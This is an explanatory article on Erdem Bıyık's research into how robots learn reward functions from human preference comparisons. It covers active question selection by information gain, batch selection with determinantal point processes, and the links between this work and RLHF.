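# Erdem Bıyık on learning rewards from human preferences and the limits of RLHF

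## Erdem Bıyık and how robots learn goals from comparisons

Erdem Bıyık is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how robots can learn what people want from small amounts of human feedback. According to his CV, he studied electrical and electronics engineering at Bilkent University in Ankara, moved to Stanford in 2017, and finished his PhD there in 2022 under the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, working on reward learning with Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan. Since August 2023 he has been an assistant professor at USC, where he leads the Lira Lab. Much of his research builds on a simple procedure in which a robot shows a person two ways of doing a task, asks which is better, and works out from the answers what it should aim for.

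### Why ask for comparisons

A robot that learns or plans needs a reward function, a rule that scores each behaviour, and it tries to maximize that score. An engineer can try to write the rule by hand, but it is easy to get wrong. Stanford News (2019) gave the example of a car in a computer game that was instructed to optimize for speed and spun in circles, because its instructions didn't include driving straight. An engineer could add a term for progress along the track, but would then have to find the next gap in the rule. According to the Stanford AI Lab blog, the more complex the robot and its tasks, the harder it is to hand-write a reward that encodes good behaviour in every setting the robot might meet.

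The usual alternative is to show the robot what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains the demonstration. The method assumes that the demonstration is close to the best possible one. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) argues that this is rarely true because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints to move at once, and people have cognitive limits. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, he includes even driving among the tasks where demonstrations are unreliable.

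Demonstrations can also fail to convey the goal of a task. In one experiment from Sadigh's lab, described in I-Connect007's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019), people tried to teach a robot arm to point at a spot on the ground while avoiding an obstacle and staying below a certain height. After 30 minutes of demonstrations, the arm avoided the obstacle on its own, but it pointed straight up instead of at the spot and went above the height limit.

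A person could instead watch the robot and score what it does, for example by rating a grasp from 0 to 10. According to a 2018 post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, people probably can't give such scores reliably or precisely. The post proposes using preference queries, which show people two options and ask which they prefer. The options are trajectories, each a sequence of the robot's states and actions, and a person can choose between them without knowing how to control the robot.

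Sadigh's lab combined comparisons with demonstrations, and the combination did better than either alone in simulations and on real robots, Stanford News reported. Bıyık's thesis describes one such method, DemPref, which starts from demonstrations and then refines its estimate by asking questions. In a user study, participants rated the robot trained with DemPref as significantly better at the task than one trained with inverse reinforcement learning, and they preferred DemPref as a training method. However, Bıyık found no evidence that they thought it was easier to use. A single choice may well be easier than a single demonstration, but over a whole session, the stronger argument for comparisons is how well the resulting robot performs, rather than the user's comfort.

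### The price of a simple answer

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two trajectories can therefore give at most one bit, however long the person watches them. Ten choices can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidate reward functions, even if the person never makes a mistake. A demonstration, by contrast, gives the learner an action at every time step.

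The thesis names this as an important limitation of comparisons, and Bıyık has kept returning to it. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, a 2025 *AI Magazine* article, he concedes that a robot may need even more rounds of such feedback than demonstrations, which is itself impractical for ordinary users. His main remedy is active learning, in which the robot chooses questions it expects to learn a lot from, either one at a time or in batches.

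### From an answer to a reward

To learn anything from a choice, the robot needs an assumption about what a reward function looks like and another about how people choose. In the basic version of Bıyık's method, the designer first picks a few features of a trajectory, such as its average speed or its distance from obstacles. The symbol φ stands for the list of feature values and w for a list of weights. The reward is the weighted sum

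R = w · φ.

The robot does not know the weights. A person who cares mostly about speed puts a large weight on speed, and a cautious person puts a large weight on distance.

People do not always choose the option with the higher reward, least of all when the two are close. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for this by making the probability of choosing a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two trajectories A and B, that gives

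P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) leaves

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ)),

where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference between the features of A and those of B. If the two rewards are equal, the person is as likely to pick one as the other. An advantage of 2 for A raises its probability to 0.88, and an advantage of 4 raises it to 0.98. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward changes nothing that the robot could observe. The overall size of w does matter: doubling every weight leaves the ranking of trajectories as it was but describes a person who chooses more consistently.

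The Bradley-Terry model is a convenient assumption, but not the only one. The older Thurstone model adds bell-curve noise to each option's reward and assumes the person picks the option with the higher total. Bıyık has also worked with models from behavioural economics that allow for systematic biases as well as random errors.

The last ingredient is Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a prior, its probabilities over the possible weights before any answers, and multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given the answers received:

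P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

Rescaling the result to add up to one gives the posterior, which is the robot's probabilities after the answers so far. The multiplication assumes that the person's weights stay the same throughout and that a slip on one question does not make a slip on the next more likely.

For example, suppose there are only two candidate rewards, which the robot considers equally likely. "Fast" puts a weight of 1 on speed and 0 on distance from obstacles, and "careful" reverses these weights. The robot shows the person two trajectories, A and B. A is 2 units faster but passes 1 unit closer to an obstacle, so ψ = (2, −1). The person picks A.

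| | "Fast" | "Careful" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the question | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward advantage of A over B | 2 | −1 |
| Probability of choosing A | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Probability after the person picks A | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The 0.77 comes from dividing 0.50 × 0.88 by the sum of 0.50 × 0.88 and 0.50 × 0.27. "Careful" remains plausible because a careful person would still pick A about a quarter of the time. If the same person saw the pair a second time and picked A again, the probability of "fast" would rise to 0.91. If the first answer had been B, it would have dropped to 0.14, a bigger change than the one in the table, because a person who wants speed would seldom choose B. Averaged over the two possible answers, the question provides about 0.3 bits of information, out of a possible one.

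In a real application, the weights can take any value, and the robot typically applies the same arithmetic to a large sample of possible weight vectors instead of two candidates.

The weighted sum is the weaker of the two assumptions. It shifts part of the engineer's work from writing the reward to choosing the features, and some preferences do not fit it. In an example from Bıyık's thesis, a robot played a variant of mini-golf with eight targets. Each user gave every target a different score from 2 to 9. A linear reward is always highest near the corners of the area the robot can reach, so a robot with a linear model kept trying shots at the edges, whatever the user thought of the targets in between. Bıyık compared it with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that assumes roughly that similar trajectories have similar rewards. After 15 questions each, the Gaussian process predicted users'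 choices significantly better, and users rated the resulting play significantly higher.

More informative answers also help. Bıyık and his collaborators have let users say that two options are "about the same", indicate how much better one is, or ask for more or less of some attribute, such as speed. For a lower-body exoskeleton, whose wearers can try only a limited number of gaits, they combined comparisons with ratings. They have also replaced the second trajectory with words, so the user watches the robot once and says something like "cut the künefe in larger slices" (künefe is a syrupy cheese pastry). Bıyık reports that this is almost twice as fast in clock time as learning from pairs. The user watches only one trajectory, and what they choose to correct also reveals what they like, since someone who mentions the slices and not the syrup is probably content with the syrup.

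### The same method under the name RLHF

Readers who know this idea at all probably know it from chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. Collect human judgements of a system's behaviour, usually choices between two outputs.
2. Fit a reward model to them, that is, a learned estimate of the reward function the people are assumed to have.
3. Train the system to score well on the reward model.

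In the *AI Magazine* article, Bıyık writes that preference-based learning is "more recently known as" RLHF, and calls it the standard technique for aligning large pretrained models with human preferences and societal values. That is a fair account of where RLHF came from. The robot that asks about A and B carries out the first two steps of RLHF, and when it then looks for the trajectory with the highest estimated reward, it does a version of the third. The term RLHF is slightly broader, since human feedback can also be ratings or corrections.

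Language-model training carries out these steps differently. The reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and produces a score, without hand-picked features such as speed or distance. Developers commonly keep the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing w · φ with the network's score. They usually fit one network that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, whereas Bıyık's robot keeps a posterior over many candidate rewards. Developers also pool choices from many annotators, while the basic robot model has one person and one w.

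These differences affect how much of Bıyık's work carries over. The model of how people choose carries over almost unchanged, but the need to learn from only a few dozen answers is much stronger in robotics, where every comparison requires producing and watching physical behaviour. In the abstract for the UC Santa Barbara talk *Robot Learning with Minimal Human Feedback*, Biyik (2025) credits RLHF and large pretrained models with breakthroughs in language and vision, and says they have had less effect in robotics because large datasets cost too much to collect there. Bıyık also wrote a 2023 survey of what can go wrong with RLHF, with 31 co-authors.

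### What Bıyık says the work is for

Bıyık says he wants robots that people without technical training can teach. He writes that adapting a general-purpose robot model to a new task usually requires hundreds of high-quality demonstrations, typically collected by remote control, which is slow, expensive and beyond most people at home. He has everyday uses in mind. "I could easily see house chores being done with robots," he told Bovitz (2025) in the USC news story *Robots, Meet Your New Teacher*, imagining a user who tells the robot to dice the tomato and then to put it in the pot.

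Comparisons are only part of that plan, and Bıyık acknowledges their shortcomings. According to the *AI Magazine* article, neither comparisons nor ratings are natural, because people teach one another by showing and talking. Several of his USC projects therefore get rewards from other sources. RoboCLIP uses a pretrained video-language model to judge how closely a robot's behaviour matches one video or one sentence. Bıyık told Hardesty (2023, *Once is enough*) that he was most impressed by needing only a single video or description, though all the tests were in simulation. ReWiND trains a reward model to estimate a robot's progress on a spoken or written task, and plays videos of successful attempts backwards to create examples of failure. Bıyık reports that an hour of practice with those rewards improved a real two-armed robot's pretrained behaviour by a factor of five.

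A three-year, $750,000 project for the US Office of Naval Research continues in this direction, teaching multi-fingered robot hands through demonstrations and spoken corrections. Its goal is "to make robot learning more aligned with how humans teach each other", Bıyık told Tang (2026) in *Multi-fingered Robots Could Transform Shipboard Operations and Autonomous Maintenance*. The lab still uses comparisons, too. Lira Lab's *News* (2026) lists a general-purpose robot reward model built on trajectory comparisons and a system that learns which vibrations a user prefers.

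In all three USC stories, Bıyık talks about making robots useful and easy to teach, and he doesn't discuss AI risk or policy. Judging by short descriptions online, his interviews elsewhere covered similar subjects. According to the Lira Lab press page, he spoke to Spectrum News in May 2026 about collecting data from humans for humanoid robots, and to the South Korean magazine *Donga Science* in late 2025 about ReWiND. A Turkish interview from 2019 covered his undergraduate years, his research and applying for a PhD, according to his own site.

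## Choosing the most informative question

A robot with a posterior over reward weights can estimate how a person would answer each possible question and what it would learn from each answer. It can then score the questions with an acquisition function and ask the one with the best score. Bıyık's main contribution here was to find a flaw in the acquisition function his own lab was using and to propose a better one.

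### Volume removal and its flaw

The lab's original method came from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Picture the posterior as a heap of sand spread over all the possible weights. Before any rescaling, each Bayesian update shrinks the heap, most of all where the answer was unlikely. Volume removal picks the question that should remove the most sand on average. For a choice between A and B, the score is

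1 − p(A)² − p(B)²,

where p(A) is the probability the robot gives to the answer A, averaged over the posterior. The squares appear because the person picks A with probability p(A), and a share p(A) of the heap then remains. The score peaks at 0.5, when the robot considers both answers equally likely.

In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that this converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions. Two years later, in *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a useless question can get the maximum score. Suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice. The person can only choose at random, so p(A) is 0.5 and the question gets the top score. But the answer halves the weight of every possible reward equally, so after rescaling the posterior is exactly what it was before.

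Volume removal had worked in practice because the search for a question rarely found this maximum. It usually stopped at a local optimum, where the options differed enough for the answer to be useful. The method still often produced pairs that a person could barely tell apart. In the paper's example, a household robot is learning how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second starts out equally likely. To split that range in half, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

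### Information gain

The replacement measures what the robot expects to learn about the weights, in bits. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and approaches 0 as the result becomes certain. Write H(w) for the robot's uncertainty about the weights and H(q) for its uncertainty about the person's answer. The information gain of a question is the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights:

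gain = H(w) − E[H(w | q)].

This is awkward to compute directly, because the weights can take infinitely many values. But the joint uncertainty about the weights and the answer is the same whichever of them the robot learns first:

H(w) + E[H(q | w)] = H(q) + E[H(w | q)].

Rearranging gives a second formula for the same quantity, and this one needs only the entropy of a single answer:

gain = H(q) − E[H(q | w)].

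H(q) is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. E[H(q | w)] is large when the person would hesitate even with a fixed reward function, because the options are about equally good for them. The best question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the robot cannot predict. This criterion needs no separate bonus for easy questions, because hesitant answers are noisy and give the robot less information.

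The table compares three questions for a robot with two equally likely candidate rewards. The last column shows the question from the previous section that distinguished a "fast" user from a "careful" one.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Fast or careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A under the first reward | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Probability of A under the second reward | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
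| Average probability of A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| H(q), in bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| E[H(q given w)], in bits | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.71 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Volume removal score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Volume removal gives questions 1 and 2 the same score, although one provides 0.71 bits of information and the other provides none. It even ranks the uninformative question slightly above the fast-or-careful one, because its score depends only on the average prediction, not on how much the candidate rewards' predictions differ.

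With continuous weights, the robot draws M weight vectors from its posterior and estimates the gain as

(1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂ [ M · P(q | w) / Σ_w′ P(q | w′) ].

The fraction compares the probability of an answer under one sampled reward with its average over all the samples. If every sample gives the same probabilities, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the question provides no information. With the two rewards in the table as the only samples, the formula gives 0.71 bits for question 1. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 samples in their experiments and scored a fixed pool of 500,000 random questions. The amount of computation grows the same way as for volume removal.

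In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trace the idea of measuring a question by its expected information to 1956 work on the design of experiments. The 2019 paper added the use of this measure for preference queries over robot trajectories, and the observation that it produces questions people find easy.

The robot also looks only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. The 2019 paper included a theorem that this shortcut comes close to the best sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022), an extended version of the work, withdraws that claim. Information gain has diminishing returns when the questions are fixed in advance, but not necessarily when each question depends on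 the answers so far, and the guarantee requires diminishing returns in the second case. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but it applies to the amount of volume removed, which can have little to do with learning, as the identical trajectories show. The case for information gain over volume removal therefore depends on experiments.

### What the experiments found

Bıyık and colleagues ran simulations on four tasks: an abstract control problem, a car on a highway, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past an obstacle. For each task they generated 100 random reward functions and simulated users who answered according to the Bradley-Terry model. They then measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. Choosing questions by information gain led to significantly faster learning on all four tasks.

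It also led to fewer wrong answers, in which users chose the trajectory with the lower reward. The table gives the average number of wrong answers per run, first when users had to pick a trajectory and then when they could also answer "about equal".

| Task | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, with "about equal" | Information gain, with "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
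| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Fetch arm | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The reduction was largest in the early questions, when the robot had learned the least. But information gain was only slightly better on this measure than picking questions at random, because random pairs are usually different enough for a person to choose between them. Volume removal was unusually bad at this because it favored pairs that were hard to choose between.

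The user studies had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for the physical Fetch. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005), and in driving and tossing they reported significantly fewer information-gain pairs that they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those two tasks, they watched one trajectory optimized for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

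These are good results for a small study, and the final comparison matters most because it tests what the robot ended up doing. But the journal paper reports the same user studies, so it does not replicate them. Before starting, participants also ranked the features in plain language to encourage consistent answers, a step that a user at home would probably skip. The studies compared information gain only with volume removal. Given the earlier work on volume removal, it is reasonable to infer that information gain beats random questions with real people, but these studies did not test that.

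In his 2025 *AI Magazine* article, Bıyık writes that information gain made learning ten times more data-efficient than the baselines of the time, such as volume removal. The experiments support the improvement better than they support the tenfold figure. Both papers describe the improvement as significant, but neither gives that figure. The user studies cannot establish it, because participants answered the same number of questions from each method and nobody measured how many more volume removal would have needed to catch up. The ratio also depends on the target accuracy. If one method stalls on indistinguishable pairs, the other can look ten times better at one target and a hundred times better at another.

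Information gain is also not the best choice for every purpose. It favours questions that help learn the whole reward function, including trade-offs that may never affect what the robot does. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) note in *APReL*, a paper on their open-source library for these methods, that two other acquisition functions need less data when the goal is just to find the best trajectory. The method also uses a model of how people choose to predict which questions will be easy. If that model is wrong about a particular user, they may find the questions hard.

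### Ties, stopping and demonstrations

The "about equal" answer needs its own probability. Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person reliably notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B)))),

with the same formula for B after swapping the two rewards, and "about equal" taking up the remaining probability. With δ = 1, a person whose two options have equal rewards says "about equal" 46% of the time. If A is better by 3, that falls to 10%. The extra option sped up learning, partly because users made fewer mistakes and partly because a tie is itself informative: it tells the robot that the two rewards are close. It also helped volume removal, since showing the same trajectory twice no longer gets the top score.

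Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a threshold in bits for each question, for instance to account for the user's time, and the robot stops once no question would provide more information than its threshold. In simulations, this rule ended the session close to the best moment. The paper proves that the rule is optimal, but the proof assumes that later questions are fixed in advance. A robot that adapts its questions to earlier answers might do better by continuing, because an answer that falls below the threshold can make the next question much more informative. The designer also has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth.

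Questions are slow at the start, when the robot knows nothing, and a demonstration can provide a rough first guess. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced the DemPref method for this, and the journal paper developed it further. The robot raises the prior probability of weights under which the demonstration scores well:

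prior(w) ∝ exp(β w · φ(demonstration)).

A small β means that the robot relies only slightly on the demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues found that 10 questions after one simulated demonstration achieved as much as 30 questions without a demonstration in driving, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 on the Fetch arm. Three demonstrations were better than one in the landing game and early on in driving, but worse on the Fetch arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce and poor ones made the robot confident in the wrong weights.

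Demonstrations should also come before questions, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. In simulations, this order was consistently but only slightly better. The DemPref user study in the previous section compared one demonstration and 15 questions with five demonstrations. DemPref chose its questions by volume removal, so the study is evidence for combining the two kinds of feedback but not for using information gain. One participant complained that it was hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out.

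### When the reward model is a neural network

The methods so far assume that the reward has only a few weights and that the robot can sample from a posterior over them. A neural network has thousands to billions of parameters, and computing a posterior over all of them is rarely practical. Without a good posterior, the estimate of information gain is only as reliable as the substitute used to compute it.

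A common replacement is to train an ensemble of several networks from different starting points and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Paul Christiano and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of RLHF with neural networks, and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. Their tests suggested that on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. In a 2023 survey, Bıyık and his co-authors warned that active learning depends on confidence heuristics that can be unreliable, citing a 2022 paper by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving. Gleave and Irving tried ensembles on language reward models and found that active selection did no better than random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so answers it rated 80% likely came up about 80% of the time, but disagreement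 among its members was a poor guide to where it was wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

A more recent test on language models gave a similar result. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studied online direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons of its own new responses without fitting a separate reward model. Active selection offered "little to no benefit" over random sampling. The paper attributes this to the variety of the responses and to how much the base models had already learned, which leave less for active selection to improve. This result puts the burden of proof on advocates of active selection. However, the paper tested only one selection strategy, which did not use information gain, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it does not rule out better methods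 or different results at larger scales.

Zhou and Biyik respond to the underlying problem with PreferenceEKF, which keeps a posterior over a neural network small enough to use. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on eight answered questions and save 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way.
2. Find the main directions in which the snapshots vary. These define a 200-dimensional subspace, and the method describes the network by its position z in that subspace instead of by all its parameters.
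3. Represent the uncertainty about z as a bell curve in 200 dimensions, with a mean and a covariance matrix.
4. After each answer, update the curve with an extended Kalman filter, a classic tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements.
5. Sample 100 networks from the curve, compute the information gain of the available questions, and ask the best one.

The filter moves the mean by

μ_new = μ_old + K (y − ŷ),

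where y is the person's answer, ŷ is the probability the network predicted, and K, the Kalman gain, is larger when the network is less certain. "Extended" means that the filter replaces the curved Bradley-Terry formula with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate. Each update uses only the latest answer, whereas the other methods in the comparison retrain on every answer so far.

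Zhou and Bıyık compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks involving walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. They gave each method 60 questions, then tested how well the resulting reward model predicted answers to new ones. PreferenceEKF matched or beat all four, and it trained about five times as fast as an ensemble. They acknowledge that the main speed comparison favoured their method, because the others had to retrain. On one task where they checked calibration, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error.

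The evidence for choosing questions actively is weaker. Zhou and Biyik tested information gain, disagreement and the entropy of the predicted answer, and report that only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five methods. Their significance tests show that most of the differences were small. The table gives the advantage of active over random selection, measured by the area under the learning curve.

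| Method | Advantage of active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around one trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling only the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

With dropout, active selection did slightly worse than random selection, and with PreferenceEKF its advantage was not statistically significant. Ensembles gained the most from active selection, but active PreferenceEKF still beat the active ensemble by 0.05. PreferenceEKF with random questions therefore did better than an ensemble with actively chosen ones. On these tasks, the method of fitting the reward model mattered more than the choice of questions. Some of PreferenceEKF's lead existed before any questions were actively chosen, since it often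 predicted answers better right after the initial eight questions.

A better reward model also did not clearly lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained control policies on the learned rewards, the policies performed similarly across all methods, and either as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

Most of the answers in these experiments came from a simulated annotator that followed the Bradley-Terry model, which the learners also assumed, and made mistakes on roughly 5 to 15% of questions. None of the five methods predicted crowdworkers' answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the annotators, which a single bell curve cannot represent. The networks in the main experiments also had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik write that it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of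 foundation models, the large pretrained models behind chatbots.

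## Choosing many questions at once

A robot that chooses questions one at a time makes its user wait after each answer while it samples new weights from the posterior and searches for the next question. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, recall that participants in the DemPref user study raised concerns about the speed. The robot also can't ask several people in parallel, because each question depends on all the earlier answers.

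Batch active learning shortens the wait between questions. The robot chooses, say, ten questions together and updates its posterior once it has all ten answers. But it chooses the tenth question without using the first nine answers, so it usually needs more answers to learn the same reward.

The questions in a batch of ten must also differ from one another. Suppose the most informative question compares a car driving at 20 metres per second with one driving at 15. A comparison of 20 with 15.1 will score almost as high, but it adds little once the person has answered the first. The ten questions with the highest individual scores therefore tend to be nearly identical.

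### From 500,000 questions to ten

Biyik and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Before the session, generate 500,000 pairs of trajectories by simulating random actions.
2. Draw 1,000 weight vectors from the posterior.
3. Compute the information gain of each pair separately and keep the best 200.
4. Pick 10 of the 200.
5. Ask the person all 10, update the posterior and return to step 2.

Random actions rarely produce good behaviour, but a choice between two bad trajectories still reveals something about the weights. The pairs only have to cover the range of feature values.

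Step 4 is the hard one. Ideally, the robot would pick the ten questions whose answers together provide the most information. But there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 questions from 200, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 700 years. The practical methods avoid this search by using only each question's own score and its feature difference ψ, and they treat questions with similar ψ as similar.

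Four of these methods come from Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, who originally scored questions by volume removal:

- Greedy selection takes the ten highest scores and ignores any overlap.
- Medoid selection groups the 200 questions into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but only with questions on the outer surface of the cloud of ψ vectors, which pushes the choices further apart.
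- Successive elimination finds the two closest questions, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

Of the four, only successive elimination weighs both score and distance when it picks from the shortlist.

### Determinantal point processes

The 2024 paper's main method uses a determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution that gives higher probability to sets of dissimilar items. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), Bıyık, Anari and colleagues had introduced DPPs as a general way to choose data for labelling, and tested them on image and other classification tasks and on robots.

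The method first measures how similar any two questions i and j are:

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / (2σ²)).

Identical questions have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how fast it falls: questions a distance σ apart have a similarity of 0.61. The method then combines similarity with the scores q, which are the information gains from step 3, in a table of numbers called the kernel:

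L_ij = q_i S_ij q_j.

The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its questions. For two questions, the determinant is

L₁₁L₂₂ − L₁₂L₂₁ = q₁² q₂² (1 − S₁₂²).

We can think of each question as an arrow whose length is its score, with smaller angles between the arrows of more similar questions. The determinant is the square of the area that two arrows span, or the square of the volume for larger batches. It is large when the arrows are long and point in different directions, and zero when two point the same way.

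The table compares two possible batches of two questions.

| | Near-copies | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, in bits | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| Similarity | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Determinant | 0.023 | 0.118 |

The near-copies have the higher total score, but the DPP makes the different questions about five times as likely.

The robot looks for the most likely batch instead of drawing one at random. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable, so the robot starts with the highest-scoring question and keeps adding whichever question gives the largest determinant. If it has already picked one of the 0.7-bit questions in the table, adding that question's near-copy would multiply the determinant by 0.05, while adding the 0.5-bit question would multiply it by 0.24, so the robot adds the 0.5-bit question.

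This shortcut can miss the most likely batch. Bıyık and colleagues also developed a more accurate algorithm, which found a batch at least as good as the shortcut's in 93% of trials with batches of 3 and 97% with batches of 20. They used the shortcut in their experiments because the more accurate algorithm is much slower for large batches.

A designer can also raise the scores to a power γ to change how much they count relative to diversity. The 2024 experiments used γ = 1. When Bıyık and colleagues tuned γ for each task in 2019, they chose 4 for the Fetch arm and 0 for driving, though the effect was slight. With γ = 0 the kernel ignores the scores, so these results suggest that shortlisting is mostly enough to find informative questions, and that the DPP helps mainly by spreading them out.

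The similarity measure has a weakness that the 2024 paper does not discuss. Swapping trajectories A and B turns ψ into −ψ. The question stays the same, but the two vectors can be far apart, so the DPP may treat them as different questions. The published algorithm has no step that removes these duplicates, so a batch could contain both versions of a question.

### Results in simulation

Bıyık and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated tasks: moving the Fetch arm, driving, tossing an object into baskets, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and controlling a swimming robot. For each task they generated 100 random reward functions and simulated users who always chose the trajectory with the higher reward. Each run had 60 questions, or 90 for Lunar Lander, which has the most features. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones over the whole run.

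The DPP method did significantly better than every other batch method on four tasks (p < 0.005). On Lunar Lander, successive elimination was best. The comparison also included simulated annealing, a general-purpose search for the best whole batch, which was given as much time as the slowest of the other methods. Simulated annealing came third overall, ahead of both medoid methods, and greedy selection came last. The 2019 paper, which used volume removal as the score, had similar results. The DPP method beat all four older methods on three tasks, and on a fourth it matched successive elimination and beat the other three.

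Choosing in batches was also much faster. The table gives the average time in seconds to generate one question, which for batches is the time for a whole batch divided by ten.

| Task | One at a time | DPP batches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 36.42 | 2.89 | 13 |
| Tossing | 46.21 | 2.89 | 16 |
| Lunar Lander | 69.42 | 3.04 | 23 |
| Swimmer | 146.32 | 2.89 | 51 |
| Fetch arm | Too slow to measure | 3.36 | – |

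In practice, a user would wait about half a minute and then answer ten questions without a break.

However, the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of possible trajectories, while the batch methods chose from the prepared list. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could bias the times. They argue, though, that batch methods compute information gain only once every ten questions, and that a one-at-a-time method would still have to sample from the posterior after every answer, even if it used the list.

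The reply is right that batches would still be faster, but probably by less than the table indicates. Greedy selection takes 28.5 seconds to produce a batch for the driving task, nearly all of it spent on sampling weights and scoring the list. A one-at-a-time method that used the same list would have to repeat that work for every question, taking about 28 seconds each time. On this estimate, a fair comparison would make batches about ten times faster on every task, because each batch contains ten questions.

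The one-at-a-time method did poorly on Lunar Lander and tossing because its continuous search often failed to find good questions, so its results on those tasks are weak evidence about batching. Biyik and colleagues accept that choosing questions one at a time from the list would yield more information per question than the DPP method, but call it too slow. However, the lab's 2019 experiments on information gain had chosen single questions from a list of the same size, using 100 posterior samples instead of 1,000. A like-for-like comparison therefore looks feasible, and it would have shown how many extra questions batching needs.

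In a test limited to four minutes of computation, the DPP method clearly beat both one-at-a-time selection and random questions, but the simulated users answered instantly. If a real person took 10 seconds per answer, each driving question would take 46 seconds in total with one-at-a-time selection and 13 seconds with batches, which would reduce the speed advantage of batches from thirteenfold to less than fourfold.

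The best batch size depends on how burdensome waiting is compared with answering. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because early answers are the most informative and the robot should use them quickly. The fast updates of PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Biyik's method from the previous section, also shorten the wait, but the robot still needs each answer before it can choose the next question.

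### What the 2018 guarantee covers

According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post about the 2018 paper, convergence "is guaranteed under some additional assumptions" for greedy selection and successive elimination. The theorem compares the volume each method removes from the posterior with the volume removed by the best possible strategy that adapts to every answer. With batches of b questions, each method removes at least a share 1 − ε of the volume that this strategy removes, after b ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For batches of ten and a share of 90%, the guarantee applies after 230 questions if the best strategy asks 10.

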